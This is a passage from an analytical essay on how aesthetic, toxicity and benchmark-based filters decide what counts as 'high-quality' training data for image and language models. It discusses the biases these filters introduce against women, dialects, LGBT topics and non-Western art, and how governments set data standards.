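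The Japanese prints' high scores also fit poorly with the imperial reading. Taylor and colleagues respond that western artists have been fascinated by "eastern" aesthetics for centuries. That is true, but an explanation that covers both the high scores of Japanese prints and the low scores of Islamic art is hard to test. A fairer test would compare similar works, such as Persian miniatures and small European portraits. Whatever the reason for the scores, a developer who filtered museum images at 6.5 would lose everything from several cultures.

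### Cityscapes yes, Cubism no

The second art collection, 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, avoids part of this problem. Most of its artists are Western and worked between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, so the works vary much less in culture than in style.

| Group | Works | Scored 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 4.9% |
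| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 634 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 646 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 97% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 | 99% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 0% |

Cortès and Blanchard painted French street scenes. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, these two painters account for 70% of the high-scoring cityscapes, and cityscapes by other painters score about as high as landscapes.

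Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". Photorealism explains the scores of abstract art, but Impressionist paintings did nearly as well as Realist ones, and woodblock prints look nothing like photographs. Dalí painted impossible scenes in meticulous detail, but none of those works passed. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu, adds further doubt because it found that the predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and AI-generated images. A preference for recognisable, pleasant scenes may fit the evidence better than photorealism.

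### Women, faces and the "male gaze"

Taylor and colleagues connect the high scores for captions about women with the "male gaze", the idea that western art has long depicted women for the pleasure of male viewers. Developers at the image-generation company Krea, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), similarly call the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures".

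The paintings complicate this reading. The female nude is a central example in writing about the male gaze, yet only three of WikiArt's 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or higher. Portraits in general did far better. The caption results may therefore partly reflect the kinds of pictures in which women appear online, such as carefully lit portraits by photographers who sell their work. That pattern would still be gendered, but it would have begun with the photographers.

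Tests on faces have not found a simple preference either. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that five models trained on people's choices between images gave higher scores to attractive faces, but it found no discernible pattern in the LAION predictor's scores. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 real photographs. Both changes tended to lower the predictor's score a little, as did similar changes outside the skin. But darker skin raised the score on computer-generated faces, so an audit that used only those faces would have reported a strong preference that was almost absent on real ones.

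### Two quality scores, different pictures

The CLIP filter and the aesthetic filter both favoured captions that mention women. However, the CLIP filter kept slightly fewer female faces than male ones. Taylor and colleagues did not classify faces, so their results don't show whether the aesthetic filter would widen or narrow that gap.

The difference is clearer in where the images come from. CLIP favoured stock-photo sites and online shops, whereas independent artists and photographers are better represented at an aesthetic score of 6.5. Sites such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px join the 25 largest sources, which together supply 52% of the images, compared with 36% at a score of 4.5.

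A plain product photo labelled "stainless steel kettle, 1.7 litres" could thus be high-quality by one score and worthless by the other, and the reverse could be true of a photo of a misty valley captioned "Sunday morning".

### Who supplied the ratings

Taylor and colleagues also reconstructed how Schuhmann built the predictor. They used public code, documentation and an explanatory video they found through LAION's chat server. The predictor's training data combined three sets of ratings.

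| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Kind of image | Photographs entered in online contests | AI-generated pictures | Web images, collected to teach the predictor about lettering |
| Raters | Members of the contest site DPChallenge | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

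Many of the raters probably had similar backgrounds. DPChallenge is an English-language site for photographers, and its ratings date from 2002 to 2012. In the Simulacra set, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of the ratings. According to the set's documentation, the participants were mostly western and their preferences are "not universal among humanity".

The three sets also measure different things. DPChallenge members judged each photograph as an entry in a themed contest, while the other raters judged each image on its own. The AVA paper reports that photographs in contests on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. A model trained on all the marks as if they were comparable can therefore learn to score frightening pictures lower, even if they were good entries.

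Schuhmann made the remaining choices by eye. In the video, he says that "from [his] subjective taste" it was best to include each dataset once. Because the datasets differ in size, this made contest photographs about 60% of the images. In his announcement, he writes that some more complex models predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but the linear model produced the most appealing results "in our subjective view" when it ranked images from LAION-5B.

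It was reasonable for the developer to look at what the filter actually selected, because the ratings covered few ordinary web images. But this rules out the common defence that the filter is neutral because it was chosen for accuracy. The developer had a measure of accuracy and overruled it because he liked other pictures better. He was open about this and invited others to improve on the model. Thoukydidis and hlky later called the rating data "limited" in *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE* and announced a plan to crowdsource more. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a new predictor as of January 2026.

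### What an average leaves out

Documentation for the predictor, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, describes its output as how much people like an image "on average". Suppose ten people rate three images:

| Image | Ratings | Average | Kept at 6.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten people give it 7 | 7 | Yes |
| B | Five people give it 10, five give it 2 | 6 | No |
| C | Ten people give it 6 | 6 | No |

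The filter keeps A, which nobody loved, and discards B, which half the people gave the top mark. It also cannot distinguish B from C. A model trained to minimise squared error behaves the same way, because the average is the single guess with the smallest squared error. For B, guessing 6 gives a mean squared error of 16, while guessing 10 gives 32.

AVA's compilers recorded the full spread of votes for each photograph to preserve information about disagreement. They found that the images people disagreed about most tended to be "non-conventional", for example because the photographer had used a technique in a new way. However, the predictor was trained only on the average votes. In the other two sets, most images had just one rating, so there was no disagreement to record for them.

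A more accurate predictor would not remove the problem. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* introduces a test of 1,000 images rated by people with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography. The LAION predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with theirs, while Baidu's model reached 0.74. But the raters first had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement, because the team had found that this ability varies widely and that training does not reliably improve it. When several raters worked on one ranking, their standards clashed, so the team had each person rank a separate set of images. Baidu's model is better at predicting the taste of people Baidu selected for their aesthetic judgement, but whether it is a better measure of quality depends on whose taste should count.

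### When someone asks for an ugly picture

Many developers now also use reward models, which score images for overall quality and are often trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Developers use these scores mainly to improve image generators, but also to filter datasets, as Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias at the End of the Score*. Most reward models take the user's prompt into account, so they could in principle give a high score to an ugly picture if the user asked for one.

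Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, first released in December 2025, tested whether they do. The researchers had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that rating guidelines treat as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours, drawn from 12 aspects of an image. Ten image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. The reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. The researchers used a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with people's, to decide which picture fitted that prompt better.

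HPSv3, a recent reward model, gave the higher score to the better-fitting picture only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, an older model that measures only whether an image matches a text, did so 97% of the time. In another test, the researchers edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad. Given a prompt for an angry face, HPSv3 picked the right one 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

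HPSv3 scores images from roughly 0 to 15. For 2,928 contest photographs with deliberate imperfections such as blur or grain, it scored a clean computer-generated version 5.9 points higher on average, even when the prompt asked for the imperfection. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, lower than images from most modern generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

Some models did better. The reward model PickScore was right 85% of the time on the first test, about the same as GPT-5 Chat. BLIP also did well, though it had an advantage because the task was only to match the text and BLIP has no training in what people find attractive. Its success still shows that the prompts were not too difficult to understand. HPSv3 often gave more weight to polish than to the request.

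Abdel Magid and colleagues also found social effects when they repeatedly adjusted generated images to raise the images' reward scores. With PickScore, the rate of sexual or otherwise explicit content rose by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. With two other reward models, software classified more than 80% of the images of Black people as White after the adjustments. This procedure optimizes for the score much more strongly than a filter does, so a dataset filtered by the same models would probably change less.

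### What most people want

Defenders can reply that most users want attractive images, so a system that produces them by default serves people well. Someone who asks for a picture of rye bread probably does not want it blurred and badly lit. On this view, many of the qualities in the tests are simply technical flaws.

Guo and colleagues accept that average preferences exist and that a system may reasonably follow them by default, but they object when that default overrides an explicit request. They argue that only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that even blur can convey movement or mood. They also point out that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image produce both polished and deliberately unattractive pictures, so a system can please the majority and still serve users who want something else.

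The reply is convincing for people who use image generators. The defence is also weak because the data behind a reward model may not record what most people want. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of the raters for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. The developers removed much of the disagreement before calculating any preferences, by requiring raters to agree with professional artists 80% of the time and by training only on pairs of images for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%.

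The case against aesthetic filters for training data is less clear. Filtering happens before anyone uses the model, so it can't take users' requests into account, and a model may struggle to generate kinds of images missing from its training data. Yet Guo and colleagues found that generators without the extra tuning for attractiveness handled the unusual prompts reasonably well, so their training data had kept enough variety after any filtering. A lenient threshold may therefore do little harm of this kind, but a threshold of 6.5 would have removed all 4,968 of WikiArt's abstract paintings.

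## Quality as the absence of unwanted content

Developers may not want a model to learn from a page even if it is fluent and informative, or from an image even if it is beautiful and well captioned. They therefore also filter out pornography, hate speech and other material they consider harmful, and often treat this as part of the same job as removing junk. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models. The report on Google's Gemma models describes both jobs together as the removal of "harmful or low-quality content".

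Hardly anyone claims that filters for "harmful" or "offensive" text are neutral in content, because both words express a judgement. The remaining dispute is about who should set the standard and about the filters' effects, since a filter with an openly stated and popular aim can still remove the wrong text.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words whose presence causes an item to be removed. Shutterstock, the stock-photo company, published the best-known one, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which it used to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In its notes, the company says the choice of words is "subjective" and varies between cultures, and it gives the test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

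Researchers at Google later used the list to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used training dataset. They discarded every document that contained any listed word, but a word that makes a bad search suggestion can easily occur in a document worth reading. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "ass" was one of the five listed words that matched most often in a sample of web text. The filter would therefore discard the bakery's recipe if a reader had commented that the bread "saved my ass" at a dinner party.

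A toxicity classifier is a model trained on examples, usually online comments, that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It takes the surrounding words into account, so it can in principle distinguish an insult from a news report about one. But it also reproduces the judgement of whoever labelled the examples.

Toxicity classifiers differ in what they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three on the same text. Perspective, a Google tool, flagged 459 sentences; profanity-check, an open-source tool, flagged 2,155; and the classifier used to clean Dolma, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Two developers who use different classifiers to remove toxic text may therefore remove mostly different sentences.

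### What the blocklist removed from C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The discarded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430.

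Long documents fare badly because a single word is enough to remove them. If each token has a probability *q* of being a listed word, the chance that a document of *n* tokens fails is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If listed words occurred at random, once per 10,000 tokens on average, a 300-token page would have a 3% chance of failing and a 3,000-token page a 26% chance. Swear words cluster in certain kinds of writing, so real pages differ, but the rule still penalises length, which has nothing to do with offensiveness.

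Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 discarded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary to see what the list had caught. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some others contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, religion and infant care.

The auditors also used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly identity words were associated with removal, but did not publish removal rates for the words. "Lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual" had the strongest associations, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. The presence of "heterosexual" suggests that the list catches discussion of sexuality in general. In a sample of 50 discarded documents, the auditors judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. So the list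 mostly removed what it was meant to remove, but it also wrongly removed many documents on a subject that already attracts prejudice.

The audit does give removal rates by dialect:

| Variety of English | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The blocklist sharply reduced the already small share of documents in African American English, from about 0.11% to 0.07%. One cause is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without giving offence, and the list applies regardless of who is speaking.

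However, the figures depend on a model trained on tweets, which assigned each document to its most probable variety. Deas and colleagues found that such software often mistakes keyword lists for the dialect. If it did so in C4, some of the 42% would be spam. These errors may not explain all of such a large gap, but determining how much they explain would require reading the documents.

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web data. The C4 blocklist also affected the vocabulary of T5, a language model trained on that dataset. Because the T5 team derived the model's tokens from the filtered text, T5 had no token for "sex", and its tokenizer split the word into "s" and "ex".

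### Small losses, unevenly spread

A high removal rate for a rare dialect does not show how much a filter changes a dataset overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this overall change for people named on web pages. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl, matched names to Wikidata entries, and recorded each person's gender and origin. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

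| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
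| Resemblance to popular links | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The blocklist removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, but it removed so few overall that women's share of the total fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Part of the gap reflects the filter's purpose, since the Western women that it and the other harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors. The researchers write that these filters always affect women more than men, but the differences for Hatebase and Perspective are tiny and not entirely consistent.

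The last two rows are classifiers like GPT-3's. They removed far more text, and removed men at higher rates than women. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the harm filters flagged. The version based on popular links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Filtering only for resemblance to trusted text may therefore raise the concentration of text that a harm filter would remove. Developers describe both kinds of filter as improving quality, but the two serve different goals.

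### How DALL-E 2 lost images of women

In 2022, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI set strict thresholds, preferring to discard acceptable images rather than keep unwanted ones, because it is much harder to make a model forget something than to teach it something later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

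OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. Either could have left fewer women in the data without anyone intending it.

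To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the two datasets to guess which dataset an image came from, and calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The company illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so the remaining data is two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Dividing each animal's original share by its share after filtering gives each dog a weight of 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5 and each cat a weight of 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75. A dog then counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the even split.

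With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within 1% of their original levels. But the method restores only the balance of the unfiltered data, in which most chief executives were men. It also makes the model learn more from the remaining images of women, without restoring any that the filter wrongly removed.

For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Much of the bias had therefore come from the breadth of the filters, which OpenAI could reduce while still filtering out graphic sexual content.

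### An audit of four filters in 2026

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published an audit that covers more groups. They applied four filters to English sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin. Three were the Shutterstock blocklist, Hatebase and Dolma's toxicity classifier. The fourth, HateBERT, is a language model with further training on posts from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse. The table gives the share of sentences each filter flagged. ("Cisgender" describes people who are not transgender.)

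| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The researchers conclude that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, especially transgender people, but only the blocklist shows this pattern for transgender mentions. Hatebase shows the reverse, which they attribute to a lack of words about transgender people in its list of slurs. The three guardrails they tested, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs after training, flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones.

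The blocklist's rates are far higher than the 2% to 4% that Stranisci and Hardmeier had found, because the researchers calculated them only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Such rates cannot show how often a group loses text, as an invented example makes clear:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that mention the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by any filter | 10 | 40 |
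| Flagged by the blocklist | 8 | 20 |
| Blocklist's rate among flagged sentences | 80% | 50% |
| Blocklist's rate among all sentences | 0.8% | 2% |

Group A has the higher rate by the audit's method, but Group B loses more than twice as much text. The 76.8% figure means that the blocklist flags most of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter flags. Even this reading is uncertain, because the four rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. They would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had triggered one of the four filters, so the researchers must have counted some sentences differently from how they describe.

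The most extreme result concerns Central America. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention the region's people, and two of the guardrails flagged over 95%. There were more than 400 such sentences, so these rates don't come from a tiny sample. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the same sentences, and in a smaller sample even one flagged sentence would round to a higher percentage.

A few repeated words are a more likely explanation. Hatebase and HateBERT flagged almost none of these sentences, and Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%, so the sentences probably contain sexual vocabulary and little abuse. The United Nations classification that the researchers used places Mexico in Central America, and pornographic sites often sort videos by nationality. Several hundred near-identical lines from a few such sites would produce this pattern. The researchers do not list the words that triggered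 the blocklist or count the websites involved, and they calculated their margins of error as if every sentence were independent. Until someone checks the words and websites, the figure is weak evidence for the audit's suggestion that filters erase Central American culture.

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also describe the harm of keeping it and the harm of removing it, which is a sensible approach because it makes them weigh both errors. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. Their most common reason for keeping text was that it contained practical information, such as how doctors examine warts, and the next was that it expressed a political viewpoint.

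The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% does not estimate how often filters are wrong in general. The two students agreed on 85% of sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both mostly chose to keep text. They also disagreed with the filters about what a model should learn, which is partly a question of values, so other readers, such as parents of young children, might have removed more.

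### A defensible aim and a crude test

None of these findings makes it wrong to filter harmful content. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl, even after filtering. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that LAION-5B contained links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the dataset offline. Such images are illegal to possess, and no plausible account of a model's purpose would justify keeping them.

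Privacy is another reason to filter. Predecessors of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly. OpenAI notes that this could raise privacy questions if the images include photographs of people. The company found a few hundred copies in tests with 50,000 prompts. Filtering also worked as intended, since OpenAI's filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent imagery when users asked for it.

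Whether content is harmful depends on who is speaking, to whom and why, but a filter that has to process billions of items can practically check only simple features. The word "sex" is easy to find and often appears in pornography, so filters use it as a proxy, but it also appears in advice on contraception and in laws against discrimination. The five Hatebase terms that matched web text most often included "married to", which must catch far more wedding announcements than hate speech.

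A crude test also lets harmful text through. People can express hatred without using any listed word, and none of the four filters in the 2026 audit checks for private data. Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged thousands of sentences that all four had passed, 34% of them for privacy. These flags are only a rough sign of what the filters missed, because the students would also have kept most of what the guardrails flagged.

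The right test also depends on how the model will be used. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that in an earlier experiment, models trained without toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. A company that wants software to help moderators find abuse would therefore remove the examples it needs if it filtered out toxic text.

So a developer has to defend both the aim, which may take only a sentence, and the choice of this particular test. Defending the test requires showing that the harmless text it discards is an acceptable loss and that a narrower test would not achieve the aim. OpenAI's experience with DALL-E 3 suggests that a narrower test is sometimes available.

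### Standards set by governments and owners

Some governments and company owners state openly what they want models to learn or express. China's rules for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The same rules require them to improve the quality of their training data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must filter all their data for illegal and harmful content with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. They also may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, which includes political offences such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. Like C4's rule, this one is all or nothing, so a foreign newspaper with too many forbidden political articles would be excluded entirely, including its recipes.

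The US government has instead adopted the language of neutrality. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" rules out answers that favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

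The order applies to what models produce and contains no rules for filtering training data, so it influences that data only indirectly. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, instructed agencies to put the order's principles into contracts. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of the model, its training or its data. They may also ask what a developer did during training that affects factual accuracy. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

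Agencies were still putting the order into practice in late 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause on AI around the start of October (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier version, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Later in October, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Hickok (2026) criticised Vought's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

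The order's idea of neutrality is value-laden. Its only example of a dogma is DEI, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts, although researchers also study both as factual questions. (Vought's summary of the principle leaves out the words "such as DEI".) The order also condemns "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", a phrase that is hard to apply to OpenAI's reweighting for DALL-E 2. The reweighting changed how often the model showed women, but it did so to undo a change that the filter had caused. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether one treats the filtered or the unfiltered dataset as normal.

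Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, went further and proposed changing the text itself. In June 2025, he wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain the model on the result. He complained of "garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data and asked users to send "divisive facts" for training.

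Almost everyone would welcome a factual correction such as deleting a wrong date. But someone has to decide which information is "missing", and the posts gave no procedure for that or for settling disputed errors. Rewriting can also hide more than filtering. A filter that discards an article leaves the others as their authors wrote them, whereas a rewritten article may attribute to its author a view that the author never held.

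### Declared and undeclared values

Values are easier to challenge when they are declared. Anyone can read Shutterstock's list and object to a word on it, or read the Chinese rules and see that they protect a political system. The US order relies on a similar idea, since it lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions, specifications or tests behind a model's ideological judgements. The same idea would be a good reason to publish the filters used on training data. But the guidance makes questions about training optional and discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data, so a vendor could probably comply without revealing any filter.

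A ban on intentional bias would also miss most of what the audits found. Filters removed discussions of same-sex marriage from C4 and images of women from DALL-E 2's training data, and neither loss required anyone to intend it. OpenAI had declared its aim but still called the effect on women unexpected, and discovered it only by comparing models and captions from before and after filtering. Outsiders can learn from a statement of values what a filter is supposed to remove, but they need the discarded data to see what it actually removed.

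Publishing a standard also does not make it legitimate. A developer in China cannot opt out of the state's values, while a developer who dislikes Shutterstock's list can use another one or none. An undisclosed private filter may do little harm if it removes only a fraction of a percent of the text, but outsiders cannot find out how much it removes. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not mention filtering harmful content from the training data.

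## Quality as better benchmark scores

If quality is defined by benchmark scores, one dataset is better than another when the same model scores higher after training on it. A developer can then treat resemblance to Wikipedia, a close match between image and caption, or visual appeal as a guess about which data will help, rather than as a definition of quality, and check the guess by training models. Nguyen and colleagues, who object to filters that favour English, also measure a dataset's quality by the performance of a model trained on it from scratch.

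Defining high-quality data as data that improves benchmark scores is the strongest engineering defence of neutrality, because quality is then measured by an experiment that other people can repeat, and the result doesn't depend on whether they like the data.

### A contest between datasets

Gadre and colleagues' DataComp competition applies this standard by varying only the dataset. In its main track, participants choose a subset of the pool, train a CLIP model on it, and test the model on 38 benchmarks, from ImageNet to satellite photographs and slides of tumour tissue.

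The contest fixes the number of pairs the model is trained on, counting repeats, not the size of the dataset. At the largest scale that number is 12.8 billion, so the model goes through a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs twice and one of 3.2 billion four times. The organisers removed near-copies of the test pictures from the pool and kept three tests secret to stop a dataset from winning by including test pictures.

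The table gives results at the largest scale. In most retrieval tests, a model has to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| The rule used for LAION-2B | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
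| Top 30% by CLIP score, if also similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

Every filter beat the unfiltered pool in every column. The last filter produced DataComp-1B. A model trained on that dataset, with the same design and amount of computing as OpenAI's original CLIP, beat CLIP by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet. DataComp-1B also beat OpenAI's and LAION's datasets when Gadre and colleagues trained smaller models, so its advantage was not limited to one model.

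Repeating the largest experiment takes 81 hours on 512 specialised processors, which few outsiders can afford, but a run at the smallest scale takes four hours on one of them. The ranking of filters at one scale predicts the ranking at another fairly well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

### Ratings that did not help

Experiments like these can show that a plausible idea of quality is wrong. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 24 million examples for training models that answer questions about images. The team had AI models rate each exchange from 1 to 5 on its formatting, the relevance of the answer, whether the question requires the image, and how well the question corresponds to the image. They got the best results by keeping a broad range of examples instead of filtering aggressively by these ratings, even though high ratings on all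 four seem like a reasonable description of good data.

The ratings might have been more useful on messier data. The team had already cleaned the collection, and 97% of the exchanges scored 4 or 5 for formatting, so little bad formatting was left to remove. Mathematics problems tended to score lower on all four ratings, and questions about charts scored lower on the rating for how much a question needs its image. A strict filter would have removed many of both. The team's 11 benchmarks included science questions and charts, so the same filter might have looked better with other benchmarks.

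Wiedmann and colleagues also found that between 2% and 3% of the images in three rival collections appeared in common benchmarks. When the team removed these images and retrained the models, average scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. In FineVision, the overlap was about 1%, and the score fell by 1.6 points. Higher scores that seem to show better data can therefore come partly from leaked test material, which is why the precautions in DataComp matter.

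### The winner depends on the test and the budget

In the DataComp table, the LAION-2B rule was best for retrieval but third on ImageNet and in average score.

A filter can make a model worse at one task while raising its average score. At the second-largest scale, Gadre and colleagues kept only pairs whose English caption contained the name of an ImageNet category. Compared with training on the raw dataset, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 45.9% to 56.1% and the average over all tests from 43.7% to 46.6%. But the score on retrieval, which matters for image search, fell from 41.9% to 35.2%.

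The best filter also depends on the amount of computing. The filter that scored highest at the largest scale averaged 14.4% at the smallest, while filtering by CLIP score alone averaged 17.3%. The model saw each pair about nine times at both scales, so repetition does not explain the reversal. A small laboratory and a large one may therefore need different data from the same source to get the best scores.

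The winning filter also favors images that resemble those in ImageNet, one of the tests. It sorts the pool's images into 100,000 groups by appearance and keeps those with English captions from the groups nearest to ImageNet's training pictures. Adding this step to the CLIP filter raised the average score by 1.3 points. ImageNet and six variants of it make up 7 of the 38 tests and account for about a third of that increase. The rest came from other tests, so the filter did more than prepare the model for ImageNet. Still, according to Nguyen and colleagues, 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Great Britain, and a filter that looks for similar pictures will tend to reproduce that emphasis.

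Gadre and colleagues defend using ImageNet as a rough guide because accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.99 with the average across all their tests. They add that ImageNet is an incomplete guide, since its correlation with individual tests varied widely and was sometimes negative.

### English-only data on other tests

In *No Filter*, Google DeepMind researchers examined what happens when developers judge the same models by less familiar tests. They trained image-text models on three versions of Google's own web data: pairs with English captions only, pairs from the whole world with their original captions, and the same worldwide pairs with the captions translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training, and the researchers trained three models on each version to see how much results varied by chance.

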